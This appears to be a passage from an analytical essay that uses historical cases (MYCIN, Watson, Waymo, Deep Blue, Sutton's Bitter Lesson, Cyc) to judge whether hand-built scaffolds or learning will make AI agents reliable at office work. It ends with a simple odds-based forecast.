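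MYCIN, a Stanford program that chose antibiotics, did well in a blind comparison published in 1979. Outside specialists approved 65 percent of its choices for ten meningitis patients, a higher share than for any of the five Stanford faculty members they also graded. But no hospital adopted it for routine care. Typing in one patient's details could take half an hour, and the program had no other information about the patient.

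IBM's Watson was closer to today's workarounds, because it used a lot of computation on every answer. To play the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it ran on 90 servers, generated many possible answers to each clue, scored the evidence for each, and buzzed in only when its top score was high enough. It beat two of the best human players, and IBM then adapted it for medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a version for recommending treatments and shelved it in 2016 without using it on patients. The hospital had changed its records system during the project, and the software didn't work with the new one.

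*Jeopardy!* covers a wide range of subjects, but each clue has a known answer, which the host confirms within seconds. Cancer doctors often disagree about the best treatment and may wait months to find out whether it worked. IBM could take Watson's servers and software into the hospital, but it had no equally easy way to check answers there. Later language models have far more medical knowledge than Watson did, so its failure is weak evidence of what computers can do for doctors now. It is still a good reason not to assume that an agent that passes automatic tests in programming will be as reliable at work that only an expert can judge.

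### Driverless cars

Driving is the closest comparison to office work, because nobody can list everything that might happen on a road. Early progress was fast. In 2004 the best vehicle in a desert race organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency, covered about seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started a project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis for the following year. Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

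Waymo took the more laborious approach to self-driving. Its cars carry radar, many cameras and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. They also rely on detailed maps that Waymo makes of each area in advance, and they can request advice from remote staff. Tesla chose a cheaper and more elegant approach that uses cameras and a neural network without such maps. Its robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, almost five years after Waymo's driverless service, and had a Tesla employee in each car. Waymo's equipment has also become much cheaper. A lidar unit cost about $75,000 in the early years, and in 2017 Waymo said it had cut that by 90 percent.

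The clumsy solution therefore came first, and it is now very safe on average. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that, over 271 million driverless miles, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Waymo puts the reduction at 82 percent, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026.

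The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The difference varied widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco.

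Waymo is a better precedent for Wilson's argument than Deep Blue. Its individual cars don't learn on the job. Engineers improve the software centrally with data from the whole fleet and send out a new version, much as AI companies release new models. Cars updated this way crash less often than human drivers, even though roads are full of surprises.

Self-driving cars still can't handle some of those surprises. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Even before then, it had offered those rides in only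 five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries and called such episodes largely isolated. But it had already paused freeway rides in May over work zones, and in June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen similar incursions. The regulator believed the earlier fixes had not worked.

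A fault that lets cars enter closed lanes in work zones hardly affects a crash rate, because few of the miles are in work zones and most of these errors do no damage. The fault also tends to recur, since every car on the same software version has it. Several runs of one language model may likewise all get the same tax rule wrong. A person who had strayed into one closed lane would probably watch for the next, but Waymo's cars needed a software update.

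Office agents have some advantages over cars. A car must act in a fraction of a second with the computer it carries, so it can't compare four attempts before acting. An office agent can work all night, and someone can check its draft before it's used. Its mistakes are much less likely to injure anyone, so employers may accept a higher error rate. Wilson can therefore reasonably expect supervised office work to take less time to automate than driving did.

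The advantage is smaller for unsupervised work, partly because reliability is slow to prove. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 job in 1,000, a firm would have to check about 3,000 jobs and find no serious mistakes. Waymo can combine results from a fleet doing the same job, but a design firm that sends 50 invoices a month would need five years, and by then it would have replaced the model several times.

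### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019) argues from cases like chess and Go that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use ever more computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge. In the 1970s, speech recognition programs built around knowledge of words and the vocal tract did worse than statistical programs that computed more. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes with networks that learn. Sutton says built-in knowledge always helps at first, but later stops producing gains and can even hold back progress.

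The half of Wilson's argument that relies on making many attempts at a task fits Sutton's view well, because this is a kind of search, and Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. The other half starts with the mechanisms of human memory and replaces them one by one, which fits poorly with Sutton's warning against building in "how we think we think". Hand-designed memory categories and fixed sequences of steps could easily become obsolete as models improve. One early sign is that keeping the plain history in context often worked better than dedicated memory systems.

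But Sutton is writing about the long run, while Wilson is making a claim about what comes first. Both would be right if scaffolds made AI reliable and learning later made the scaffolds unnecessary. For that to happen, hand-built methods would have to reach the level of a competent employee before they stop improving. They surpassed the world champion in chess, but in Go they stopped improving before they reached professional level.

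Sutton's account of Deep Blue also differs from Hsu's. Sutton describes a simple, search-based machine defeating the approach of researchers who wanted to use human understanding of chess. Hsu describes a fast machine that lost to Kasparov until his team gave it more chess knowledge. Sutton is comparing Deep Blue with programs that searched much less, while Hsu is comparing it with its own earlier version, which knew less chess. Hsu's account is probably more useful to a company that wants a reliable product next year, because the final improvements needed to reach a particular goal may require hand-built knowledge, even if that knowledge is worthless ten years later.

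Stockfish's later history suggests which workarounds might last longest. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. They later removed the hand-written rules for judging positions but kept the fast search. If scaffolds go the same way, repeated attempts and outside checks will outlast elaborate instructions on how to take notes.

### Comparing the answers

These are rough answers to the four questions. The Wrights' aeroplane is missing because theirs was the cheap approach.

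| Case | Closed environment? | Cheap checks? | Did costs fall? | Did it reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Yes | Yes | Yes, quickly | Yes |
| Hand-built Go programs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaseous diffusion | Yes | Yes | Not enough to compete with centrifuges | Yes |
| Birkeland-Eyde | Yes | Yes | Not enough | Partly, where power was cheap |
| XCON | Mostly, but parts kept changing | Yes | Computing did, upkeep stayed high | Yes, for one company's orders |
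| MYCIN | No | No | Computing did | No, despite a good test |
| Watson in cancer care | No | No | Computing did | No |
| Waymo | No | Partly | Yes | Partly, in some areas |

Success is more closely associated with easy checks than with falling costs. All three methods that reached their goal had easy checks, and Watson no longer had them when it moved from the quiz show to the hospital. Go shows that easy checks aren't sufficient. Falling costs seem to matter more for how widely a solution spreads. The US government was willing to pay almost any price for enriched uranium, but farmers couldn't do the same for fertiliser.

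Office work doesn't fit in any single row. Preparing invoices looks much like XCON's job, with definite rules that somebody has to keep up to date. Editing an interview is closer to cancer care in that two experts may disagree about the result and the audience's verdict comes late. Wilson's claim is about office work in general, so no one case can settle it.

### The stopgaps nobody remembers

The table is also biased, because people are much more likely to remember a stopgap that worked. Few people now cite Cyc in arguments about AI, although it closely matches the idea of a laborious substitute. Starting in 1984, its developers spent decades entering millions of common-sense statements into a computer by hand, but never achieved the general intelligence they wanted. Fritz Haber is best known for his nitrogen process, but he also spent years in the 1920s trying to extract gold from seawater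 to pay Germany's war debts, and failed because seawater contains far too little gold.

The historical record can be badly distorted if failures are forgotten more often than successes. Suppose people try 100 laborious solutions and 20 succeed. If later writers remember 80 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, they will know of 16 successes and 8 failures. The success rate will look like two in three, although the true success rate was one in five.

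These examples are also biased in the order of events they show, because hardly anyone builds a clumsy solution after an elegant one arrives. Had BASF's process existed in 1900, Birkeland and Eyde would have had little reason to develop their arc process. Nearly all famous clumsy solutions would therefore predate the elegant ones even if elegant solutions usually arrived first.

### How much weight to give the cases

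One way to decide how far history should move a forecast is to use odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Deep Blue's win in 1997 is evidence about whether AI will be able to edit a podcast by 2030 only if both outcomes reflect some general tendency, and a handful of cases picked with hindsight can't establish much of one. The multiplier on the odds should therefore be close to 1. For work with easy, trustworthy checks, 1.5 seems reasonable, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 60 percent. For work that only an expert can judge, MYCIN and Watson suggest a multiplier slightly below 1, such as 0.8, which would lower 50 percent to 44 percent.

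Direct measurements should count for much more than analogies with chess or uranium. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests agents on real freelance projects, so both their rapid progress and their many failures there are direct evidence about knowledge work.

History is more useful as a guide to delays. Driverless cars took eight years, not the five Brin forecast, to reach a few suburbs of one city, and 14 years after his forecast most people still can't order one where they live. Forecasts for unsupervised AI in open-ended office work are probably too early, and so are those for learning in the weights, including Sholto Douglas's prediction for 2026. Moving both back doesn't change which is likely to come first.
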